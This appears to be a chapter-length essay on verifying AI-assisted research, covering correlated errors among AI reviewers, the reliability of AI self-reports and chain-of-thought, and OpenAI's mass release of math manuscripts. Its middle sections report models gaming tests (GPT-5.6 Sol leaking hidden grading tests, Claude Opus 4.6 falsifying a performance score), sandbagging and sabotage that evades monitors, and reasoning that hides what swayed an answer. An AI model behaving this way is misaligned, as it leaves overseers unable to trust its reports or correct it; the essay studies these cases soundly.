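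Shared errors also matter when researchers use AI judges to produce data. If ten judges each vote on 100 items, a statistician might treat the 1,000 votes as separate observations. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, counting votes this way made the gap between two systems look statistically significant when a test that counted each item as one observation found no significant gap.

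### Reviewers who use the same AI

Scientific journals and conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because reviewers notice different things. Baumann, Pei and colleagues argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) that AI reviewers don't provide this variety. In their study of submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

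That could mean that AI reviewers are consistent and people are erratic, but the AI reviewers seem to respond at least partly to style. When the researchers had a language model rewrite papers without improving the science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Human scores also predicted the conference's acceptance decisions better, although the committees may have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written. AI reviews can still be useful alongside human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that in a trial at another conference, AAAI, people preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but thought they overemphasized minor issues.

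Human reviewers can lose their independence too if they consult the same AI. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems that each ICLR review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. Overlap, the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Each review raised slightly more problems for 2027, but a third review added only 5.46 new ones on average, down from 6.12.

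Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text overlapped by 4.5 points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. When Gusev had a model polish or rewrite older human reviews without changing their substance, overlap rose by less than one point, so similar wording explains only part of the difference. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have asked an AI to find problems and then described them in their own words, which a detector could easily miss.

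The study can't establish that AI caused the increase. AI also did much of the measuring and, as Gusev discloses, wrote all of the paper's code and text. But other evidence points the same way. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) found that the reviews most similar to other reviews of the same paper tended to contain more AI-written text. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) reports that AI-assisted reviews mention originality less often. If every reviewer's AI leaves out originality, adding a fourth reviewer who uses the same AI won't fix that.

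Gusev also describes a randomised trial at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, where one group of reviewers could make limited use of AI and another could use none. The first group's reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer, while scores and decisions hardly changed. The stable scores and decisions are mildly reassuring, but reviewers' lists of problems can become more alike even when their scores stay the same.

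### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers can also help a team estimate how many errors are left. Suppose the statistician finds 12 errors in a draft of the school-hours paper and the epidemiologist finds 10, including 6 that he found too. Together they have found 16. Her list serves as a test of his reading. He found 6 of the 10 errors on it, or 60%. If he found 60% of all the errors in the draft, and that came to 12, the draft must contain 12/0.6 = 20 errors. Four are therefore still unseen. In general, if the reviewers find a and b errors with m in common, the estimate is

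total = a × b / m.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

The estimate assumes that the epidemiologist's 10 errors are a fair sample of all the errors. But some errors are much easier to spot than others, and both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. The 60% therefore mostly measures how well he finds easy errors. It overstates how thorough he was, which makes the estimated total too low. If the draft had another 15 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 4 unseen errors, when there were really 19. Reviewers who consult the same AI have the same problem, since it may lead them to find the same errors and miss the same others.

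Gusev's averages show how misleading the result can be. In 2026, two ICLR reviews of the same paper raised about 7.2 problems each on average and had 0.61 in common, which suggests a total of about 85 problems per paper. The next year they raised 7.3 each and had 1.10 in common, which suggests only 49. The estimate probably fell because the reviewers had become more alike, since authors are unlikely to have removed almost half of their papers' problems in a year.

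The estimate can also be too high. If the statistician reads mainly the methods and the epidemiologist mainly the literature review, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough. The estimate is also imprecise because the numbers are small. If they had found 7 of the same errors instead of 6, it would be 17, and with 5 it would be 24.

A team can test its reviewers more directly by planting errors. The student could put ten mistakes into a copy of his code and count how many each reviewer finds, and how many one reviewer catches that the other missed. The result applies to real errors only as far as the planted ones resemble them, so he shouldn't plant only typing mistakes if he is mainly worried about a misunderstanding about dates.

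### Which differences make checkers more independent?

Superficial differences between AI checkers seem to do very little to reduce their shared errors. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the answers and made the models' output more random, and the panel was still worth about 2.2 votes each time. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised the correlation between their errors. Using models from different companies helps only a little. In the sets of multiple-choice questions that Kim and colleagues studied, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded that minor differences in how human programmers develop software wouldn't do much to reduce shared failures.

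Adding a checker that uses a different *method* is more promising. Rounding can spoil a numerical calculation but not a formal proof of the same formula. Eigner and colleagues therefore recommend tools that use different methods, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic and numerical approximation. They admit that they are assuming, without having established it, that such tools fail in different cases. Even the separately written checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis apply the same logical rules. If several tools are given the same misreading of a claim, their agreement is no evidence that the claim was read correctly.

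Different *data* can expose errors that no reanalysis of the original data would find. If police in some counties stopped recording minor crashes around the time that schools changed their hours, everyone who analyses the police records will see the same false drop in crashes, but it might not appear in hospital admissions. The case for different *training* data is less clear, because none of the model studies above varied only the training data.

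Checkers should also have different information, or at least shouldn't see each other's verdicts. If the epidemiologist reads the statistician's approving comments first, she may check the work less carefully. But keeping checkers apart only stops them from copying each other. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer among them shared several faults with others.

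None of these studies varied the checkers' *incentives*, so the argument is only that people look harder for what they hope to find. The three authors would all like the school-hours paper to be right. A critic who had publicly argued against later school hours would examine steps that the authors would rather leave alone. He might also exaggerate any errors he found, but if he reported no serious ones, that would be better evidence than the same report from a co-author.

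A team can test which differences between checkers matter. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways in which all their separate designs could fail together, rather than relying on them to fail differently. A team can do something similar by giving its checkers a set of outputs with known flaws and choosing a second checker that catches many of the flaws the first one misses without rejecting much sound work.

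### When an AI's grade becomes a credential

AI tools now look for mistakes in papers, test whether published code runs and predict what scores reviewers will give. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) warns that scientists have often used measures like these for purposes they don't suit. She calls this mistake *inference by false ascent*. People describe a measure made for one purpose in more abstract terms, then use it for other purposes that the abstract description covers. For example, the journal impact factor originally helped librarians decide which journals to buy. People began treating it as a measure of "scientific impact", then used it to judge individual articles and their authors.

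Lee's main example is a set of models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi built to predict whether a study will replicate. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated. On 317 other studies, the models were right 65% to 78% of the time. A study counted as replicated if the team that repeated it thought so, which nearly always meant that the team had found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. By that standard, 39% of the original studies in the training data replicated. Combining the old and new data, as some epidemiologists recommend, gives a significant effect in the original direction for 68% of them. The two standards differ because a small repeat study can miss significance even when its estimate matches the original.

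Yang and colleagues described their tool as a predictor of replicability that could improve confidence in findings. Lee objects that confidence in a claim should depend on all the evidence, and the models didn't learn to predict what all the evidence supports. She also gives the best reply to her objection, which is that journals prefer significant results, so original studies may exaggerate effects, and combining them with the new data would carry the exaggeration over. Whichever side is right, her point is that someone who sees only a "replicability score" won't know about the disagreement.

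She concludes that a tool is reliable only for a particular purpose, and that scientists should publicly debate what an evaluation tool is for and how well it does that job. She acknowledges that this won't settle every dispute, but it would at least make people ask what the tool's accuracy figure refers to. In the data that Yang and colleagues used for training, predicting that every study would fail would have been right 61% of the time. An accuracy of 65% may therefore be less impressive than it sounds, although the studies used for testing may have had a different share of failures.

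An AI reviewer that gives authors useful comments may be a poor judge of which papers to publish, partly because authors can keep revising until it approves. The checker from the start of this section misses 20% of flawed outputs. If each cosmetic rewrite gives a flawed output a fresh 20% chance of passing, 67% of flawed outputs will pass within five attempts, along with nearly all of the sound ones. A pass then raises the chance that an output is sound from 70% to only about 78%, instead of the 92% it would be after a single attempt. A journal that sees only the final approval can't tell how many attempts it took.

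## What is the AI's own account of its work worth as evidence?

Suppose the epidemiologist asks the first agent why it rejected an abstract. It replies that the study had too few drivers, and that it is 95% sure the rejection was right. If the statistician had said this about a paper he rejected, she would have learned a good deal, because he would be embarrassed if she opened the paper and found 50,000 drivers in it, and she knows from past projects how often he is right when he says he is 95% sure. She can't assume that the agent would mind being caught in an error, or that it is right as often as he is when it says it is 95% sure.

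The agent's reply contains a claim about the study, which she can check by opening the paper. It also contains a claim about the agent, that it rejected the abstract because of the study's size. The second claim is harder to check but would be more useful, because she could also learn something from it about the other 1,339 rejections.

In well-documented situations, people also make up explanations of their own thinking, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They also cite earlier work in which a language model's description of how it had added numbers had little to do with how it got the sum. It would be unfair to demand perfect accounts from an AI when people don't give them either. Their worth as evidence depends on how often they are right, which researchers can measure.

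### Does written reasoning mention what determined the answer?

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work through a problem before answering. The student could read it for signs that something irrelevant swayed his agent. Suppose he mentioned in his instructions that the epidemiologist expects a reduction of about 10%. If this made the agent favour choices that lead to 10%, would the chain of thought show it?

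Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether 12 models acknowledge hints that influence their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that it did in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, with rates for individual models from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second method, which automatically accepted certain key phrases as acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models, gave a rate of 82.6%.

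| What the hint said | Switches | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

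The two figures for the professor probably differ so much because the key phrases pick up any mention of him, while the judge looked for reasoning that relied on him. If a model writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B, its reasoning mentions the hint without giving it as a reason for the answer. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so it isn't clear which method is more accurate.

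Some switches may also have been accidents. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If the same number of the 650 switches in the table's first row had nothing to do with the hint, then the hint was acknowledged in about half of the remaining switches, instead of 36%.

These rates can help the student decide how much to read into silence. Suppose a remark like his sways one in ten of the agent's choices, and the reasoning admits this 54% of the time and never admits it falsely. When the reasoning doesn't mention the remark, the chance that the remark swayed the choice is

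0.1 × 0.46 / (0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9) ≈ 5%.

Reading the reasoning therefore only partly eases his worry. He would learn more by running the agent again without the remark and seeing whether its choices change.

He should also keep the agent's reasoning, not just its final report. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%.

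*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three small and medium-sized models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider an argument it would otherwise have missed. If that argument then determines the answer, the written reasoning is accurate but incomplete. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but it doesn't help the student much, because he wants to know whether his remark affected the answer, and the reasoning omits that.

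### Can developers still monitor the reasoning?

Companies read their models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and doing so may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper with co-authors from OpenAI had already called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

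Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people asked the model to hide something. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning in innocent-looking text, and says that the model breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even if the model hides nothing, a research team may learn less from the written reasoning after the company upgrades the agent, because how much it reveals depends on the model. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warning that not having observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

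### How sure is "95% sure"?

A colleague's confidence is useful if he is right more often when he sounds surer. Seven of the 15 researchers whom Gautam, Choi and colleagues observed found that this wasn't true of AI tools. One had stopped using them because they always gave an answer, even if it didn't address his question. Another described telling ChatGPT that a citation didn't exist and getting an apology along with more citations. A chatbot's apology is weak evidence of anything, whereas a colleague's would suggest that he'll be more careful next time, since he has a reputation to lose.

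Models may still have some sense of when they are likely to be wrong. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The team can find out whether its own agent's numbers carry such information, because the student has already labelled 200 police reports by hand and knows that the agent got ten of them wrong. Suppose he asks the agent for a confidence figure on each report before showing it his labels:

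| Agent's stated confidence | Reports | Wrong | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 150 | 3 | 98% |
| 90% | 50 | 7 | 86% |

The agent is slightly overconfident, but its figures are informative. If the pattern holds for the other 20,000 reports, about 5,000 have the lower figure and contain 700 of the 1,000 or so errors, so the student could find 70% of the errors by rereading a quarter of the reports. With only ten errors in the sample, the true share of errors in that group could be quite different. If the ten errors had been spread evenly, with seven or eight among the 150, the figures would not help the student decide what to reread.

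He can't do the same for the agent's confidence in the paper's main result. If the agent reports 95% confidence that later school hours reduce crashes by 9%, there is no set of similar claims with known answers to check that figure against. AlphaFold's confidence scores deserve more weight because researchers compared them with thousands of measured structures.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal state instead of asking it for an account. Peters hoped that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP would help make models less opaque. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), looking for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

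A language model processes text in a series of layers. After layer ℓ, its state at each point in the text is a long list of numbers, h_ℓ. The researchers' method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in these numbers would change the model's final state at that point and at later ones. It averages the result over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ gives a rough estimate of the final state it tends to lead to. The model's last step then converts this estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the readout. Because of the averaging, these are words that such a state generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, and not only in one context.

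When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout includes "spider", though the word isn't in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. This is much better evidence about the process than a written explanation, because it shows that the pattern affected the answer and wasn't just a by-product.

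Another experiment shows that a model's report can differ from what it does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary of the research, describes a model reading a Spanish passage. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the same way, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The patterns the lens picks up account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the strongest of them, the model could barely do multi-step reasoning, but it could still classify text by mood about as well as before. Sorting abstracts is also classification, so much of what the first agent did might not show up in a readout.

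The lens reveals only part of the process. It works with single words and doesn't show how they fit together. If it showed "small" and "sample" while the agent read an abstract, the epidemiologist couldn't tell whether the agent rejected the study for that reason or merely noticed its size. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers haven't established how often this happens. They don't claim the lens is enough to monitor a model. The lens also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a team that rents its agents from a company usually doesn't have. Teams that run models whose internal numbers are published can try it with code Anthropic released. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on such a model.

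### Fluent prose no longer signals competence

The quality of a proof's writing used to help readers judge the mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would also write badly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

Suppose that half of all submitted papers are sound, and that 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 75% chance of being sound. If AI makes 95% of both kinds well written, that chance falls to 50%, the same as for any submitted paper. This would be true even if AI rarely made mistakes, because good writing is evidence of soundness only if flawed papers are less likely to be well written. Reviewers who still reward good writing may be misled, as the AI reviewers were when Baumann and colleagues had papers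 rewritten without improving the science.

Tao thinks requiring AI systems to write their proofs in a formal language would in principle solve most of this problem. He also warns that an AI with a goal will cheat to reach it, which matters when the check is easier to fool than a proof assistant.

### When the system is trying to pass the check

METR (2026) had trouble with cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

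Sol often passed without doing the task as intended. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way, and Sol's test result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

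| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

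A check can lose its value without changing. Suppose an agent can properly solve 40 of 100 tasks. If it finds a way around the check on one of the other 60, 41 tasks pass and 98% of the passes are real. If it finds a way around the check on 30 of them, 70 tasks pass and only 57% of the passes are real. Training can cause this without anyone intending it, because rewarding passes reinforces whatever leads to them. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs doesn't have this weakness.

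The same thing can happen to an AI's accounts of its work. If a developer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the chain of thought. It was even somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, and says that far less visible misbehaviour in future models could mean they have learned to evade detection. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.) More generally, a system's behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use if it can tell the two apart.

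### Testimony or instrument reading?

Some philosophers think we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason to doubt it. If the agent's reply to the epidemiologist is testimony, she might be entitled to believe it in the same way. If it is more like an instrument reading, she needs evidence that the agent's replies are reliable.

As Bell explains, most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, and present AI systems probably have no intentions. Some philosophers respond by changing the concepts. Ori Freiman has coined the term "AI-testimony", and Rico Hauswald redefines epistemic authority so that an AI can have it. Bell objects that new definitions do little to settle when we should rely on these systems. He would rather treat an AI as if it were a person giving testimony, and ask for each question whether the two are alike in the ways that matter.

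That seems a sensible approach, and it gives different answers for different parts of the agent's reply. The epidemiologist can cross-examine the agent like a witness, by asking follow-up questions, looking for contradictions and demanding sources. She can also start it afresh ten times and see whether it gives the same account, which no court can do with a human witness. But she has less reason to assume that the agent is sincere. She gives the statistician the benefit of the doubt partly because he would suffer if she caught him lying, and the agent has no such stake. Language models also tend to produce answers that users want to hear.

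The agent's explanation of why it rejected an abstract is a second output, which can be wrong even if the rejection was right. The researcher should therefore test the explanation's reliability separately, as she would test an instrument's, to decide how much to believe it. Unlike most instrument readings, the explanation can contain reasons that she can assess for herself.

### Using an imperfect account as a lead

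An account that is too unreliable to believe can still be useful, because it can help people decide what to check. Suppose the first agent wrongly rejected 40 of the 1,340 abstracts. If the epidemiologist reads 100 of those abstracts at random, she will find about three of the mistakes. If she instead reads the 100 rejections the agent reports being least sure about, and they include half of the mistakes, she will find 20, even though the other 80 rejections were correct. But if she found no mistakes among those 100, she couldn't conclude that fewer than 3% of all the rejections were wrong, because the agent chose what she read. She would need a random sample for that.

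Internal readouts can help in the same way. While Anthropic was auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained it. As the model typed the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the readout. An auditor who saw that word would have known which step to examine, but the proof that the model had falsified the score was in the edited file.

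The epidemiologist can also test the agent's explanation. If the explanation is that a study had too few drivers, she can change the number in the abstract to 50,000 and run the agent again. If it still rejects the abstract, the number of drivers wasn't the deciding factor. If it accepts the edited version, and also accepts edited versions of a random selection of other abstracts it rejected with the same explanation, she has evidence about how it sorts them.

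Confidence figures can also become evidence once the team has compared them with known answers on the same kind of task. If the AI mentions a shortcut in its written reasoning, that is a good enough reason to inspect the work, even though it doesn't prove that the shortcut mattered. Reasoning with no mention of a shortcut should reassure the team only a little, and a confident tone or polished prose shouldn't reassure it at all. The epidemiologist can open the paper whose abstract she first asked about and check how many drivers were studied. If there were only 312, that is a reason to leave the study out, whether or not the agent excluded it for that reason.

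## Who should check what, and who answers for the result?

The epidemiologist needs a few minutes to open one paper and look up how many drivers it covered. Doing this for all 1,340 rejected abstracts would take her weeks, and the team also has 6,000 lines of code, a table of dates and a statistical model to check. The three authors can't check everything, so they have to decide what to check first and who will answer for each part, including the parts nobody has time to check. In October 2026, mathematicians faced the same decisions on a much larger scale.

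### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and grouped the published results into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

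About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. (Xena's figure of 45% is the share of papers.) Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it published them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three was about "algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", and few people could have refereed it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Some revisions repaired proofs, and one only updated a citation.

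Within about a day, somebody had found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts. That 2.4% isn't an error rate, because it leaves out any problems not yet found. Reports differ on who found them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its internal audit found the problems. If OpenAI is right, it could have kept three wrong papers from its readers by finishing the audit before the release.

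### Why reviewers can't keep up

If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no formal proof. If two referees each spent ten working days on every one, checking them would take 4,320 working days, or about 20 years of one mathematician's time. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, the model needed about 650 hours for the 216 results, not counting its failed attempts.

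Referees also can't replace one another. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed just reading the abstracts, which filled about 40 pages.

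Mathematicians had warned about the dangers of AI for their field in the Leiden Declaration, the subject of a June New York Times article that Currier (2026) reposts in part. Journal editors were already complaining about a flood of plausible AI-generated papers with errors that were hard to spot. Such a paper takes an editor at least as much time as a good one.

### Objections and defences

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have started with the manuscripts that had been verified in Lean. Readers would then have had a smaller and safer first batch, without the three withdrawn papers, none of which had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). But other mathematicians might have spent months on problems that OpenAI had already solved. OpenAI could have avoided most of this duplication by listing the remaining problems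 and marking their proofs as unchecked.

Poorly written papers take more work to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Peter Woit of Columbia University complains in *Slopocalypse* that the collection was so disorganised that he scrolled through a long list of papers before realising it was only a fraction of them.

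The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model had failed to solve. That would help readers judge the unformalised proofs. Suppose the model can correctly solve 300 of the 4,000 problems. On the other 3,700 it usually gives up, but 2% of the time it writes a wrong proof that convinces whoever selects the results. OpenAI would then publish 74 wrong proofs along with the 300 right ones, so about one in five would be wrong. If it had posed only 600 problems, including the same 300, it would publish only 6 wrong proofs, about 2% of those published.

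OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, so readers at least know that they are closer to the first situation. The prompt, in a line thezvi quotes, told the model that even if a problem was open, it should "resolve it and present a full solution". This may encourage a model to keep trying, but also to present something that only looks like a solution. None of this affects a theorem that Lean has accepted, provided that its formal statement is right.

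Others were enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era" for mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who had proved the result about the Riemann zeta function would instantly win a Fields Medal. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level, and Sutherland himself expected most of the results to be right or fixable. Even a mathematician who agrees with all of this may still not know whether the result she wants to use is correct.

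OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding them. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that publishing over 700 files at once was a demonstration of power, and called on mathematicians to stop working with the company. One can reject the boycott and still think OpenAI should have done more of the work of sorting the files itself, because it knew which results it had checked and could have found out which ones depended on each other.

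### Ten results and time for three checks

Suppose a smaller release contains ten results. Four use the same lemma, and the other six don't depend on it or on one another. The lemma has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake, and so does the separate argument for each of the ten results. A team has time for three checks, each certain to find a mistake if there is one.

Without any checks, each of the six isolated results has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each of the other four is right only if both the lemma and its own argument are right, so it has a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong results is

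6 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.19 = 1.36.

Checking three isolated results lowers the expected number of wrong results by 3 × 0.10 = 0.30. Checking only the lemma lowers the risk for each of the four dependent results from 19% to 10%, which reduces the expected number by 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. Checking the lemma alone therefore helps more, and the team can use its two remaining checks on any two of the ten separate arguments to reduce the number by another 0.20.

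A rough formula for the value of an hour spent checking is

p × d × k / t,

where p is the chance that the part is wrong, d is the chance that the checker would notice, k is the number of results that the mistake would spoil, and t is how many hours the check takes. (It slightly overstates the value of checking the lemma, because some of the four results would be wrong anyway.) A large k isn't always decisive. If mathematicians had used the lemma for decades and it had only a 1% chance of being wrong, checking it would be worth about 0.04, and the team should start with an isolated result, which is worth 0.10.

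OpenAI's sign error was like a mistake in the lemma, because one check in the right place would have saved three papers. To find that place, a team needs a record of which results use which. OpenAI's families of results are only a rough substitute, because if a family's main result is wrong, its consequences may fail too, but an alternative proof may survive. Some of OpenAI's 14 revisions made hypotheses and dependencies clearer, which suggests that these weren't always clear in the first versions.

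In the school-hours paper, the student's table of dates is like the lemma, because all 1,080 analyses that the statistician might run use it. Someone should therefore check the table before comparing the analyses. The introduction's figure for the typical size of a high school can be checked later, because nothing else in the paper depends on it.

### Matching checks to people

The formula also helps decide who should check each part, because d depends on the checker. Suppose the code and the table of dates each contain one serious mistake, and the student and the epidemiologist each have time to check one part. The student would find the mistake in the code 80% of the time and the one in the table 90% of the time. For the epidemiologist, the figures would be 5% and 80%.

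The student is better at checking both the code and the table, but he should check the code and the epidemiologist should check the table. They will then find 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 mistakes on average, compared with 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 if they swap. If the student had also drawn up the table, that would be another reason to give it to the epidemiologist, since the student might repeat the misunderstanding that led him to use the dates of the votes.

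A team that always checks the parts with the highest value will never look at some kinds of work, so its estimates of p for that work may be badly wrong. It should therefore spend a little of its time on parts picked at random. If a random check finds a serious mistake in the introduction, the team will know it has been too relaxed about that section.

In a research project, p also changes as the work goes on. The experiment on human gates in social science placed them before the analysis and before publication, when errors were still easy to correct. If the epidemiologist finds the wrong dates before the statistician has fitted any models, the student loses an afternoon, but if she finds them after the paper has come out, other researchers may already have built on the 9%.

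### A physics paper with 5,154 authors

Even if the three authors divide the checking well, none of them will know the whole paper. Particle physicists have worked this way for decades. In 2015, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations at CERN published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in *Physical Review Letters*, in a paper with 5,154 authors.

Nobody believes that each of the 5,154 authors could defend every line. Physicists earn authorship through work on the experiment, such as building part of a detector or keeping it running. Before a collaboration submits a paper, members who didn't do the analysis review it, and everyone else can comment on the draft. The two collaborations also built different detectors and analysed their data separately, so each could compare its measurement with the other's. The evidence for the mass comes from these procedures, and it would be about as strong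 if the paper had only a hundred authors.

Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla (2014), in *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research*, explain why large collaborations can still have a problem with accountability:

1. Researchers constantly make value decisions, such as which measurements to throw out.
2. Their interests and values influence these choices, and in a large collaboration the interests may conflict.
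3. The choices are spread over many people in different places, who often don't know about each other's choices.
4. So when a critic asks why the final result came out as it did, there may be nobody who can explain and defend it.

Their remedy is a *social model* of the collaboration. Scientists already model an experiment to work out how the equipment affects the data. A social model would similarly describe who made which decisions, what interests they had, and how these could have affected the result. The collaboration could then answer for its result even though no single member knows all of it.

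AI agents make such a model both easier and harder to build. Software can automatically record every command an agent ran, which is more than most laboratories know about their members' work. But a physicist can ask a colleague why she discarded a measurement, and if her reason is bad, he can argue with her and she may change her ways. An agent's explanation of a past choice, by contrast, is new output that may be wrong, as the epidemiologist found. So a person needs to have looked at each choice the agent made, or at least to have agreed to answer for it. Even if Koskinen is right that nobody can take full responsibility for the agent's inner process, that person can still answer for the tests and for the decision to use the result.

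### Vouching part by part

The school-hours team could publish a table like this with its paper:

| Part | Who or what produced it | Check made | Person answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 60 earlier studies | First agent | Read 100 of the 1,340 rejected abstracts, picked at random; found no mistakes | Epidemiologist |
| Dates when school hours changed | Student | Compared all 40 counties with school calendars | Epidemiologist |
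| Code that joins crashes to dates | Second agent | Formal proof that the code follows a written rule | Student |
| Estimate of 9% | Third agent | Fixed the main analysis in advance; repeated it in another package | Statistician |
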